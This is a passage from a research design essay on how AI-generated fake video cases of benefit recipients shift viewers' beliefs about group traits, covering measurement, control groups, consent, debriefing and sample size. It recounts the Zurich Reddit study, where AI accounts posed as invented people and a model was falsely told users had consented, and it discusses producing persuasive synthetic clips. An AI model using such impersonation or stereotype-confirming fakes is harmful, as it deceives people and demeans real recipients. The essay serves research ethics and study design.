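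Converting a share of dollars into a share of households requires knowing how much each seller sells. If sellers receive average benefits and sell all of them, 1.6% of dollars means 1.6% of households in a typical month. If they sell a quarter of their benefits, the share of households is 6.4%, and if they sell a tenth, it is 16%. The share who sell at least once in a year would be higher if different households sell in different months.

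Researchers can at least estimate a ceiling for a narrower question, which is what share of recipient households sell half or more of their benefits. If these households receive about the average amount, their share of households cannot be more than twice the share of benefit dollars that is trafficked. The ceiling is then 3.2% at the official estimate and about 14% at the top of GAO's range, where trafficking would take roughly 7% of benefits. If viewers' average belief rose from 20% to 25%, it would move further from every figure in that range, even though nobody knows the exact figure. The ceiling is only a guide because it leaves out sales that bypass stores.

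The wording should avoid "fraud", because officials and journalists use that word and its neighbours for very different things:

- CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026) gives the share of payments that contain errors as almost 11%. Most payment errors are unintentional, as APHSA's *Fraud Prevention & Response Efforts in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2026) points out, citing the US Department of Agriculture.
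- USDA (2026) announced at least $3 billion a year of "potential fraud, waste, and abuse" in data from 29 state agencies. This refers to problems in the records, such as duplicate or dummy Social Security numbers, which the agencies were still checking. The six categories in its table add up to about $2.3 billion.
- Recipients are also victims. Hager (2026), in *Scammers Are Stealing Millions From Food Stamp Recipients*, reports that thieves took benefits from more than 990,000 households in 2025, according to Propel, a company with an app for people on SNAP.

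Without a benchmark, researchers can still measure the exemplification effect, but they can't tell whether the clips made anyone's beliefs less accurate. A belief based on invented people is poorly founded even if it happens to be closer to the truth.

### Why people overestimate small shares

People overestimate almost any small share, whether or not they have seen misleading clips about it. In 2022, YouGov found that Americans on average estimated that 21% of adults are transgender, when about 0.6% are. Journalists and many researchers treat such errors as signs of prejudice or biased media coverage.

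Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017) offer a more general explanation in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*. Someone who has met hardly any Cambodian Americans might reasonably suspect that she has missed some, since most groups people ask about are larger than this one seems to her. So she gives a higher number than her experience suggests. People also hedge downwards when a group seems very large.

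In the model, people think in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a share divided by the remainder:

log-odds = ln(share ÷ (1 − share))

The answer they give is a weighted average of what they believe about this group and what they expect of groups in general, which is their prior:

reported log-odds = w × believed log-odds + (1 − w) × prior log-odds

A w of 1 means people report exactly what they believe, and a smaller w means they shrink their answers more towards the prior. Suppose w is 0.6 and the prior is 50%. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so the second term disappears and the reported log-odds are 0.6 times the log-odds of the true belief.

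| Believed share | Log-odds | Log-odds × 0.6 | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.89 | −2.34 | 8.8% |
| 4% | −3.18 | −1.91 | 12.9% |
| 40% | −0.41 | −0.24 | 43.9% |
| 42% | −0.32 | −0.19 | 45.2% |

A person who correctly believes that a share is 2% reports 8.8% and looks badly misinformed. Reported changes are misleading too, because a two-point rise in belief shows up as 4.1 points near the bottom of the scale and 1.2 points near the middle. If the clips shifted beliefs about a rare trait and a common one by the same amount, their influence on the rare trait would look more than three times as large in the raw points.

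The model fits survey data well. Landy and colleagues applied it to a poll of 11,527 people in 14 countries. The answers typically differed by 17 percentage points from the true shares, but by 6 points from what a perfectly informed person would report after shrinkage. Respondents in every country overestimated the share of immigrants, sometimes eightfold, yet in most countries the estimate was lower than the model predicts for a group of that size. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. They found the same errors in estimates of the share of Americans who have a valid passport or own a washing machine, and fear of a minority can't explain those errors.

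Shrinkage can't fully explain the poll result. With the values in the table, it would turn a correct belief of 0.6% into an answer of about 4.5%, far below the poll's 21%. Either people shrink their estimates much more strongly, or many of them hold mistaken beliefs, or a minority of very high guesses pulls up the average. Researchers should report medians as well as means to check for the last possibility.

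Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, object that people also overestimate minorities while looking at them and remembering them. When 45% of the faces in an experiment were Black, participants' average estimate was above 50%, and shrinking towards a prior of 50% or less can't push an estimate past 50%. Participants also overestimated Black faces more than White ones when each made up a quarter of the display. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, had disputed that last result, noting that people overestimate rare marbles as well, but Kardosh and Sklar cite a preregistered replication. They accept that both mechanisms probably contribute. If noticeable people are overrepresented in memory, synthetic exemplars could work partly this way, and an experiment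 should detect it.

A control group solves most of the problem. If people who saw no clips report 8.8% and people who saw them report 12.9%, both groups have shrunk their answers, so the difference is due to the clips. But random assignment doesn't help if the clips also change how sure people feel. A viewer who still believes 2% but has become less certain, so that her w falls from 0.6 to 0.5, will report 12.5%, nearly the same as a viewer who has come to believe 4%.

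Researchers therefore need to estimate w. In *The psychophysics of society*, Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018) asked 400 Americans to estimate 24 shares with known answers, then fitted a line through each person's reported and true log-odds. The slope is w if people's beliefs about those other groups are right on average. People who knew less about politics or were worse with numbers shrank their answers more. A few such questions would give a rough average w for each experimental group, and a question about confidence could reveal doubt specific to SNAP.

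The estimated source discount also depends on w. In the earlier example with 30 clips, labelled clips had a weight of 0.2. If all three groups shrank their answers with a w of 0.6, the same formula would give a weight of 0.28, and an 80% discount would look like 72%. Raising each group's reported odds to the power of 1 ÷ 0.6 before the calculation restores the correct weight.

### Ways to ask

Percentage questions are quick, and researchers can compare the answers directly with official figures and older surveys. They work less well for rare traits. Many people round to the nearest five or ten, so a change in belief from 2% to 4% may not show up. Marghetis and colleagues tried to reduce rounding by encouraging participants to use decimals.

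Asking "how many in 1,000" lets people express a small share as a whole number, but the format has its own bias. *Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences* (Pedersen, 2021) describes an experiment in which people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. This finding concerns how people react to numbers they are given, and it may not apply to numbers they produce. Still, every participant should get the same format, and comparing answers per 1,000 with percentages from another survey would be unwise.

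The belief questions are best asked without a sentence that helps people interpret percentages. YouGov tested such sentences in 2025 by telling half of its participants, for example, that 3% of American adults is about 7.8 million people. Estimates generally became smaller, although people had not learned anything about the groups. The smaller estimates were more accurate for transgender people and gun owners but less accurate for pet owners and car owners, and the average error went up. For a rare trait, such a sentence would make the answers look more accurate and might also hide part of an upward shift.

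Asking for a full distribution gives more detail. Participants might spread 100 households over several ranges of monthly benefits, which would distinguish a viewer who thinks everyone gets a little more from one who thinks a few families get a lot more. But this takes longer, and the ranges themselves are a hint. A top range of "$2,000 or more", for example, suggests that such payments are ordinary.

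Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to report what they think. Without it, someone who dislikes SNAP may give a high figure just to express that dislike. Carpenter and colleagues paid for accurate beliefs in the main experiment and again a month later. But payment also rewards looking the answer up, and it requires a true figure to check answers against. For SNAP, such figures exist for recipients' race, age and average benefits, but not for the share of recipients who sell their benefits. Researchers could tell participants that some of the questions have official answers and that a bonus depends on one of these, without saying which.

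Some measures are less direct. In *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson (2021) asked just over 600 adults to estimate 25 facts about Great Britain, a task that looks like a quiz. Participants overestimated the share of people who are Muslim or gay and underestimated the share who receive state benefits. Landy and colleagues warn that people may overestimate a group's size because they are unsure about it, so such answers don't necessarily reveal prejudice.

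Participants could also be asked to choose between people. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* gives the example of participants who would not openly say that they prefer male immigrants but might still choose men's profiles. In a SNAP study, participants could pick which of two fictional applicants an inspector should check. Their choices would show the direction of a bias but could not be converted into percentage points of error.

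Real decisions are useful outcomes because they cost participants something. Carpenter and colleagues included donations among their outcomes, and a SNAP study could let participants give part of their bonus to a food charity. However, a small gift might reflect a belief that recipients cheat, dislike of recipients, or a tight budget. Donations are therefore useful for testing whether a shift in belief has consequences, once another question has established the shift.

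### Polite answers and guessed purposes

People may hide opinions that they think will make them look bad. This is more likely for feelings about Black recipients than for a guess about how many households sell benefits. It distorts the comparison mainly when one group hides more than the other. Thirty clips of Black women could make some viewers notice that race is the subject, and these viewers may then answer more carefully than people in the control group, which would make the clips' effect look smaller than it is. Anonymous answers help, and so does placing the race question among similar questions about other programmes.

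Participants who guess the study's purpose can push the result the other way. Someone who has just watched a series of clips of women selling food stamps, and is then asked to estimate how many recipients sell them, can tell what answer the researchers expect and may give it. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect, and *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) treats it as one of the main confounds in this kind of research. Asking the same question immediately before and after the clips makes the purpose even more obvious.

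Researchers can mix in clips and questions on other subjects, and ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. A stronger check is to tell a random part of the control group which answer the researchers expect. If telling them moves the average estimate by one point and the clips move it by six, participants' desire to please the researchers is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

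### Doubt about real recipients

Learning that some clips are fake could protect viewers' beliefs about the group but also lead them to dismiss real people. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second deepfake experiment, a general warning lowered guilt ratings for the genuine video too. A study of synthetic exemplars should therefore include at least one true case that the researchers have verified. A recipient who lost her benefits to thieves would be suitable, since this happened to many households.

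After the synthetic clips, participants would see the true case and say how likely it is that the person and the event are real. To interpret their answers, researchers would need the same answers about a fake. If labels reduced the share of viewers who believe the fake from 60% to 40%, and the share who believe the true case from 80% to 60%, the gap would still be 20 points. The labels would have made people more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. Researchers could also check whether the true case changes estimates of how many recipients are victims of theft. If it changes the estimates only among people who saw no synthetic clips, the clips have made honest testimony less useful.

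### A short questionnaire

The table gives suggested wording for each of the seven quantities. It includes two questions about the share that has a trait, because only one of the two has an official answer.

| Quantity | Wording | Figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group with a trait (behaviour) | "Think of 1,000 US households that received food stamps (SNAP) last month. In how many did someone exchange at least half of that month's benefits for cash?" | Unknown; the ceiling is about 32 at the official estimate and 140 at the top of GAO's range |
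| Share of the group with a trait (make-up) | "Out of 1,000 people who receive food stamps, how many are Black women or girls?" | 140, or somewhat more, because some records lack race |
| Share of people with the trait who are in the group | "Out of 1,000 Black women and girls in the United States, how many receive food stamps?" | Roughly 240 |
| Size of the group | "Out of 1,000 people in the United States, how many receive food stamps?" | About 120 |
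| Perceived variability | "Out of 100 households on food stamps, how many receive less than $200 a month, how many $200 to $599, and how many $600 or more?" | The average is $341 |
| Liking | "How do you feel towards people who receive food stamps, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm)?" | None |
| A new individual | "A woman with two children starts receiving food stamps this month. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that she will sell any of them?" | None |
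| Policy support | "Should the government spend more on food stamps, less, or about the same?" | None |

Each of the first two questions needs a follow-up, "How sure are you of that answer?" The questionnaire should also ask about a few shares unrelated to SNAP, such as the share of people who hold passports, to estimate w. The number questions should come before the ones about liking and policy, because a participant who has just called for cuts may pick a high figure to justify them. Questions about whether the women in the clips were real, and whether they were typical of recipients, should come last, because asking them earlier would prompt doubts that viewers might never have had on their own.

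If there is room for only a few questions, researchers should keep the first two and their follow-ups. They should name one of the two as the main outcome before collecting any data, because with eight outcomes there is a considerable chance that at least one will look significant by luck. For clips about who recipients are, the main outcome should be the question about make-up. For clips about selling benefits, it has to be the question about behaviour, even though the true answer is unknown. A version for immigrants or any other group can keep the same wording, but it is worth looking for a trait with a reliable official figure before making the clips.

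## Choosing the cases and the comparison groups

Once researchers have chosen the question participants will answer, they have to decide what those participants will see first and what the comparison group will see instead. Most of these decisions involve a tradeoff between control, which lets researchers identify what caused a shift in beliefs, and realism, which lets them apply the result to an actual platform.

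### Designing the cases

An invented group gives researchers the most control. They could describe people who receive a fictional benefit in a fictional country, and set the base rate themselves. Participants would have no earlier beliefs about the group, and no real members would suffer if the clips left an impression. This is a good way to test the models of category learning against each other, but it would probably exaggerate the effect on beliefs about food stamp recipients, because most people already have firm views about them. A little-known real group would be a risky compromise, because a handful of demeaning clips could become most of what a participant knows about it.

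If the group is real, the trait should have an official prevalence figure and be common enough for researchers to find real examples. Selling food stamps meets neither condition, since nobody knows what share of recipients do it and researchers would struggle to find sellers willing to admit it on camera.

Having no earnings from work is a better trait to use. It was part of the stereotype in the SNAP videos, and official records imply that it is true of 46% of recipient households with children. Being out of work is also not a crime, so the clips can be much less demeaning.

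A picture alone can hardly show this trait. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the image generator Qwen-Image with pairs of opposite requests for the same scene, such as a Black person and a White person sprinting on a track. According to an AI judge, both pictures showed what the prompt asked for in 57% of attempts when the pair differed in age, and in 12% when it differed in socioeconomic status. The team had selected difficult scenes, where the generator tended to draw a stereotype. Even so, the parents in the clips would have to say aloud that nobody at home works.

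Extreme clips, such as one of a woman screaming at a cashier, are closer to what spreads on TikTok than typical clips are. But they differ from typical clips in emotional force, the same problem as in the study of failing farms. Calm clips avoid this problem and are easier on participants, but they may understate the effect of a feed full of angry clips.

Using many different cases protects the result from the quirks of any one face or script. Researchers could make a pool of about fifty clips and draw a random selection for each participant. To test whether viewers are counting people or stories, they could show some participants one clip repeatedly and others a series of new faces speaking the same script. If new faces add influence and repeats do not, viewers are counting people.

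The SNAP clips were videos, so video should be the main format, but a small extra group could read the transcripts. Text offers more control, since a researcher can change one word and leave everything else alone, while the face, voice and room in a video can all affect participants' answers. If the readers' beliefs shift as much as the viewers' do, later studies can use text, which is also cheaper and easier to check.

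Researchers can show the clips alone or inside a feed. Participants who see only the clips will watch closely and soon guess the subject. A mock feed, which mixes the clips with posts about sport and cooking, hides the purpose better and lets people scroll past as they normally would. Participants then see different amounts, so the fair comparison is between everyone who received one feed and everyone who received another. Analysing only those who watched every clip could bias the results, because these people chose to watch and may have had stronger views about food stamps to begin with.

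### The comparison groups

The table shows one complete proposed design. Every participant scrolls through a mock feed that contains thirteen short videos among other posts, then estimates how many of 1,000 food stamp households with children have no earnings from work. Thirteen is convenient because six out of thirteen is 46%.

| Group | The thirteen videos | Compare with | What the difference measures |
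|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | Neutral subjects, such as gardening | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Synthetic cases | Invented parents who say that they get food stamps and that nobody at home works | No exposure | The whole effect of the clips |
| Group cue removed | The same parents, without the words about food stamps | Synthetic cases | The part of the effect that depends on linking the parents to food stamps |
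| Selected real cases | Real recipients, all without work, who say much the same | Synthetic cases | Whether an invented person has more or less influence than a real one |
| Proportionate cases | Six invented recipients without work and seven with | Synthetic cases | The effect of one-sided selection |
| Counter-stereotypical cases | Invented recipients who all work | No exposure | How far cases that contradict the stereotype shift beliefs |
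| Statistic alone | Neutral subjects, plus a post that gives the official figure | No exposure | How far an accurate number shifts beliefs without any cases |
| Labelled synthetic cases | The synthetic cases with an AI label | Synthetic cases | The source discount |

The baseline group watches something neutral so that it spends as much time in the feed as the other groups. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used a similar control, in which participants talked with an AI about a non-political topic. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) left out such a group in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. There are no comparable results for clips about benefit recipients, so a first study needs the baseline group.

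Suppose the average estimate is 55% with no exposure, 58% with the group cue removed and 64% with the full synthetic clips. The full clips raise the estimate by nine points, but three of those points come from watching parents talk about being out of work, even when nothing identifies them as food stamp recipients. The other six depend on the group cue. Without the cue-removed clips, a researcher would attribute all nine points to the link between recipients and joblessness.

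To make the comparison with real people fair, researchers should film the real recipients first and base the synthetic scripts on what they say. If both sets of clips then shift estimates equally, generative AI would still make a difference through the number of one-sided cases it lets someone produce.

A trait with a true share near the middle of the scale also makes the counter-stereotypical group easier to interpret, because estimates have room to move both ways. If people put a trait at 5%, cases that contradict the stereotype could lower the average by at most five points, and a small shift might reflect the limit of the scale. Answers from participants shown the statistic need more caution, because someone who has just read "46%" can repeat it from memory without believing it.

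Researchers should check whether people in the labelled group noticed the label. In a German experiment on nutrition advice, only about 42% of those who read an AI-labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source (Hedrih, 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*). If 42% of viewers notice a label and discount the clips by 63%, the figure from Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, while the rest don't discount them at all, the average discount is only 26%. That would be a fair estimate of the effect of a small platform label, but it would understate how much people discount a clip they know to be fake. Showing a full-screen notice before each clip would give a better estimate of that discount. Analysing only the people who noticed a small label would not, because they may be more careful viewers in general.

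Running all eight groups is expensive. A study that can afford only four should keep the groups that see no cases, synthetic cases, synthetic cases with the group cue removed, and synthetic cases labelled as such. It could then measure the effect of synthetic cases and how much labelling reduces it, but not whether real people chosen just as selectively have the same effect.

### How the comparisons can go wrong

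Changing the group in a prompt often changes other things in the picture. Alvero and colleagues gave 27 image generators prompts that differed only in details such as race, sex and occupation. On both of their main automated measures of attractiveness, every generator's White faces scored higher than its Black faces. The average gaps were 0.61 and 0.74 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 and 0.38 in photographs of real people. A researcher who compared images prompted with "White recipient" and "Black recipient" would therefore also be comparing faces that differ in measured attractiveness, and people tend to judge attractive faces more favourably.

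The generator may also fail to produce counter-stereotypical cases. In scenes where Qwen-Image always drew the stereotype by default, Dai and colleagues found that it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It still drew the stereotype for 31% of the requests for the opposite. When they asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every picture they sampled showed a man. Researchers who keep trying until they get a usable counter-stereotypical clip may end up with stranger or clumsier footage in that group.

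Production quality can affect how credible a video seems even when the content is identical. Wegmann and colleagues laid a faint ghost image over a genuine educational video, and its average credibility rating fell from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7. To detect such differences, researchers can ask people outside the study to rate every clip for anger, attractiveness and polish, with any mention of the group cut out. If the ratings differ between two sets of clips, the sets may have different effects for reasons unrelated to the group. The simplest way to prevent this is to use the same footage in both conditions and change one spoken sentence.

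Viewers may also recognise one set of clips as fake more often than another. In a later experiment by Wegmann and colleagues, 54% of viewers thought that a video with a synthetic face and voice had been altered, compared with 14% for the original recording. People who suspected alteration found the video less credible (r = −.40). Suppose 30% of viewers spot the fakes in one set and 60% in another, and they all give those clips 63% less weight. The average weights are 0.81 and 0.62, so the first set will seem about 30% more persuasive even if the cases themselves are equally persuasive. Researchers should measure how often people call each clip fake in a pilot study, and match the sets on that rate before the main study.

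The control clips can change beliefs too. A mother who says that nobody at home works may make viewers think of food stamps even if she never mentions them. This would produce a gap between the cue-removed group and the no-exposure group, like the three points in the example above, but so could a general impression that many parents are out of work. Asking participants at the end how they thought the parents got by would help distinguish these explanations. If most answer "benefits", the researchers have not removed the group cue, and the comparison understates its effect.

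Answering survey questions can itself change people's beliefs. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which answering questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when each question offered a conventional explanation as an alternative. Asking how many households have "no earnings" might likewise suggest that the number is large. Researchers could instead ask half the participants how many households do have earnings, then convert those answers into estimates of households without earnings.

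### What happened on Reddit

Researchers could get the most realistic result by posting synthetic cases on a real platform and telling nobody. A University of Zurich team did something close to this between November 2024 and March 2025, when it ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content, and the team did not ask for permission from the moderators or users.

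The accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' announcement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some identity or personal experience. Many of the comments were therefore synthetic exemplars in the sense used here, but the experiment measured changes of opinion, not beliefs about how common anything is.

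The team also had another AI model infer the users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. In the prompt, the team falsely told the model that these users had given informed consent, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Swissinfo later quoted an official who was concerned that this profiling might have broken data-protection law.

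An ethics committee that reviewed the project called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The moderators say the team switched from general arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers defended the secrecy by arguing that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Their argument has some merit, since people who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully, and researchers can't observe how an unsuspecting forum reacts if they warn it first. The university at first took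 a similar position, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important.

Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish, so there were no published results to weigh against the harm. The team told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March, and the moderators told users on 26 April, almost six weeks later. People who had read a comment without replying may never have found out. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell laboratory that studies online communities, asked whether users would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Withdrawing from a study cannot undo that kind of damage, because it affects the whole community.

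### Review and consent

Researchers can obtain informed consent without revealing everything beforehand. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants consented and an ethics committee approved the work, but participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A study of synthetic exemplars could tell people that they will scroll through a feed, that some posts may be false or insulting to certain groups, and that they will get a full explanation afterward. If the consent form also mentioned AI, it could act as a warning and lower trust in every clip. The groups would still be comparable, but the estimated effect would apply to people who had been warned.

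The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants must know about the risks even if these are low. US rules let a review board waive consent only under certain conditions, which Sen and colleagues list. One is that the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. Researchers would struggle to argue this, because a mock feed with willing participants meets the scientific need well enough.

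Sen and colleagues compare studies of harmful online content with medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Some of the rules for such trials are easy to apply here. Researchers should show that no safer method would answer the question, use the lowest dose that will work, and let people leave without losing their payment. They should also consider harm to people outside the study, in this case recipients who meet a participant after the clips have lowered her opinion of them, or who see a leaked clip.

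Roughly one American adult in ten receives SNAP, so a national sample of 4,000 would include about 400 recipients. They may find the clips humiliating in a way that other participants do not. Excluding them would prevent this, but the sample would no longer represent the country. It would be better to say on the consent form that some posts show people on benefits in a bad light, and to let anyone skip those posts and still receive full pay. Researchers could also pay a panel of recipients to watch the clips beforehand and reject any that are harsher than the research question requires.

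The need for a safer alternative suggests starting with experiments on an invented group, which can settle how the effect grows with repetition or depends on labels. Researchers can then test a favourable trait in a familiar, real group by showing clips of recipients who work. Participants might come away believing that more than 54% of these households have earnings, which would be wrong but not insulting. Neither kind of experiment can show how strongly people respond to cases that confirm a hostile stereotype. If that question still matters afterwards, the earlier results will give researchers a much better idea of how few people and clips they need to answer it.

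### Testing the debriefing

Researchers usually explain the deception at the end of a study and assume that this undoes its effects. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*. Misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who had a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in a group that had seen no misinformation. The standard debriefing worked better for harmless myths, such as toilets flushing in opposite directions in each hemisphere.

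Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, used material closer to synthetic exemplars. Their 366 participants read about an invented study, with two invented firefighters as cases, which suggested that firefighters who take risks do better at their job. Average agreement with this claim rose from 4.26 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale. It was still 5.10 after the researchers told participants that all of the material was made up, so about 65% of the shift remained.

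Giving people something to replace the false impression did work. Siebert and Siebert gave three arguments for the opposite view to some of the participants whose opinions had stayed shifted. Their average fell to 3.87, close to the 3.99 they had started from, while a group that received no further help stayed at 5.25. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for conspiracy theories, which raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 in their first study. A second conversation then rebutted the AI's false claims, and belief ended 5.8 points below where it had begun.

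Clayton and colleagues also tested a stronger debriefing. Immediately after the questions, participants read a detailed fact-check and had to tick a box affirming that they had seen false information. In two experiments this improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard version had no discernible effect. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and the team did not test whether the improvement lasts.

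These results pose a problem for clips about a group, because the clips make no general claim that a fact-check could rebut. Telling participants that the parents don't exist is only a retraction, which left most of the firefighter effect in place. The debriefing also has to give the true share and explain that the researchers picked only parents without work. This is another reason to choose a trait with an official figure. The figure also guards against overcorrection, where participants leave believing that hardly any recipients are out of work.

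Researchers should test their own debriefing in a pilot study. Some participants would see the clips, go through the debriefing and then answer the belief question. If their average is still clearly above that of people who saw no clips, the debriefing has failed and researchers should delay the main study. In the main study, they should also debrief anyone who closes the feed early, by message if necessary, because the people most upset by the clips may be the most likely to leave.

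Measuring whether the effect lasts is harder to reconcile with prompt debriefing. Participants who have to answer again in a week must either keep a false impression until then or learn the truth and spoil the measurement. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs had declined, although forgetting may explain part of this, and small effects on people's plans for their health had disappeared. The result is reassuring about careful, immediate debriefing but is weak evidence about people who have to wait. Researchers should therefore keep delayed debriefing for invented groups and favourable traits.

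### What to publish

A finished study would produce a set of tested clips and a record of which ones shifted beliefs most. Other scientists need the clips to check for differences in tone or quality. Sharing such material is common in the field. Wegmann and colleagues released all their videos, and Costello and colleagues put every conversation online. Reposting a lesson about viruses does no harm, but someone could use a convincing video of an invented benefit recipient to mislead people without having to alter it.

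Researchers could publish the questionnaire, the analysis code, anonymised answers, the outside ratings of each clip and a few stills with a permanent, visible watermark. They could share the full videos and the prompts with other researchers who have ethics approval and agree not to pass them on. During the study, the feed should stream the clips without a download button and keep a label in each file identifying it as AI-generated, although neither would stop a participant from filming the screen.

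Researchers should take similar care when publishing the findings. Readers need to know the average shift, how uncertain it is and whether labels reduce it, but not which scripts worsen beliefs most or which kinds of people are easiest to influence. Publishing those details would give propagandists information they can't get from view counts, since a clip that everyone watches may change nobody's estimate. If a platform needs the details to decide which videos to label first, the researchers can share them privately.

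## Setting the sample size, the dose and the follow-up

The estimates given by Peter and Zerback's students had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If estimates vary that much, a two-point rise in the average estimate is a standardised effect (d) of only about 0.1. Most exemplar experiments have been far too small to detect an effect that small.

### How many people

Power is the chance that a study will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With a test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is

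n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors from zero at which a difference between two groups counts as significant. The 0.84 is the extra margin, also in standard errors, that the true difference needs for a study to reach significance 80% of the time. Detecting an effect of 0.1, or two points, therefore requires about 1,570 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.05, or one point, requires about 6,280. A study with the four essential groups would need about 6,300 people in total to detect two points and 25,000 to detect one.

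The source discount is harder to estimate than the effect. Suppose unlabelled clips raise the average estimate by six points and labelled ones by 2.2, a discount of 63%. With 1,570 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the labelled clips' effect would run from about 0.8 to 3.6 points. Even if the researchers knew the six-point effect exactly, they could only place the discount between 40% and 87%.

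### Asking the question beforehand

Much of the variation in people's answers exists before they see the clips. If participants also answer the same question beforehand, a regression can remove the part of the later answer that the earlier one predicts. This multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two answers. At a correlation of 0.7 the factor is 0.51, so 1,570 people per group becomes about 800, and 6,280 becomes about 3,200. Subtracting the first answer from the second reduces the sample less, because the factor is then 2 × (1 − r), or 0.6.

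The first question may change how people respond to the clips, because it makes the study's purpose more obvious and may lead people to stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the two designs in six studies and found that asking beforehand gave similar effects with much better precision. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, then ran a much larger test with 13,163 Americans in six well-known experiments on policy opinions. Asking beforehand made the effects 20% smaller on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In the three experiments that compared separate groups of people, it also made the standard errors 31% to 48% smaller.

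If asking beforehand shrinks the effect by a fifth, from 0.1 to 0.08, the required sample at a correlation of 0.7 is about 1,250 per group. It would be 800 if the effect stayed at 0.1, and 1,570 with no earlier question. Asking beforehand is still worthwhile, but it no longer halves the required sample.

Putting more questions between the two measurements did not help in Jordan and colleagues' surveys, where the effects shrank very slightly more as the distance grew. By contrast, *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* reports two experiments in which repeated questions seemed to make effects larger, because people took the chance to revise their views. The most worrying result for a study of synthetic exemplars is in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments* (Christiani, Kelly and Morgan, 2026), which found little bias from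 asking about racial resentment beforehand but did find bias from asking people how far they endorsed stereotypes.

A sensible compromise is to ask the baseline question a week or two earlier, among a dozen other estimates, in a survey that appears unrelated. A random third of participants should not get the question. Comparing them with the rest would reveal a large distortion from asking it, but a distortion of 20% would be too small to detect. Some people will not return for the second survey, and *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the promised gain in precision assumes a design loses no participants. If a fifth drop out, researchers have to recruit 1,000 people per group to end up with 800. These losses can't bias the comparison between groups, because they happen before anyone is assigned to one.

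Showing every participant both the clips and a neutral feed, in turn, would require even fewer people, but it suits this topic badly because the effect of the clips can carry over into later answers. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that the combined estimate is off by half of any difference in carryover between the two orders. Suppose the clips raise estimates by six points, and four of those points remain when the same people answer again after the neutral feed. People who see the neutral feed first carry nothing over. Comparing the two groups gives the correct difference of six points in the first round and two points in the second, for an average of four. Testing for carryover first doesn't solve the problem, because that test usually has less power than the test for the effect itself.

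### How many clips

Adding participants can't make up for too few clips, because the clips are also a sample, drawn from all those someone could have made. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) showed that ignoring the sampling of either participants or stimuli can seriously bias the analysis, and proposed mixed models as the remedy. A mixed model estimates the average effect and how much it varies between people and between clips.

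The simplest version is for an experiment in which each person sees one clip, either with the words about food stamps or without them. The answer of person i after clip j is

answerᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁cᵢ + tⱼ + uⱼcᵢ + eᵢⱼ

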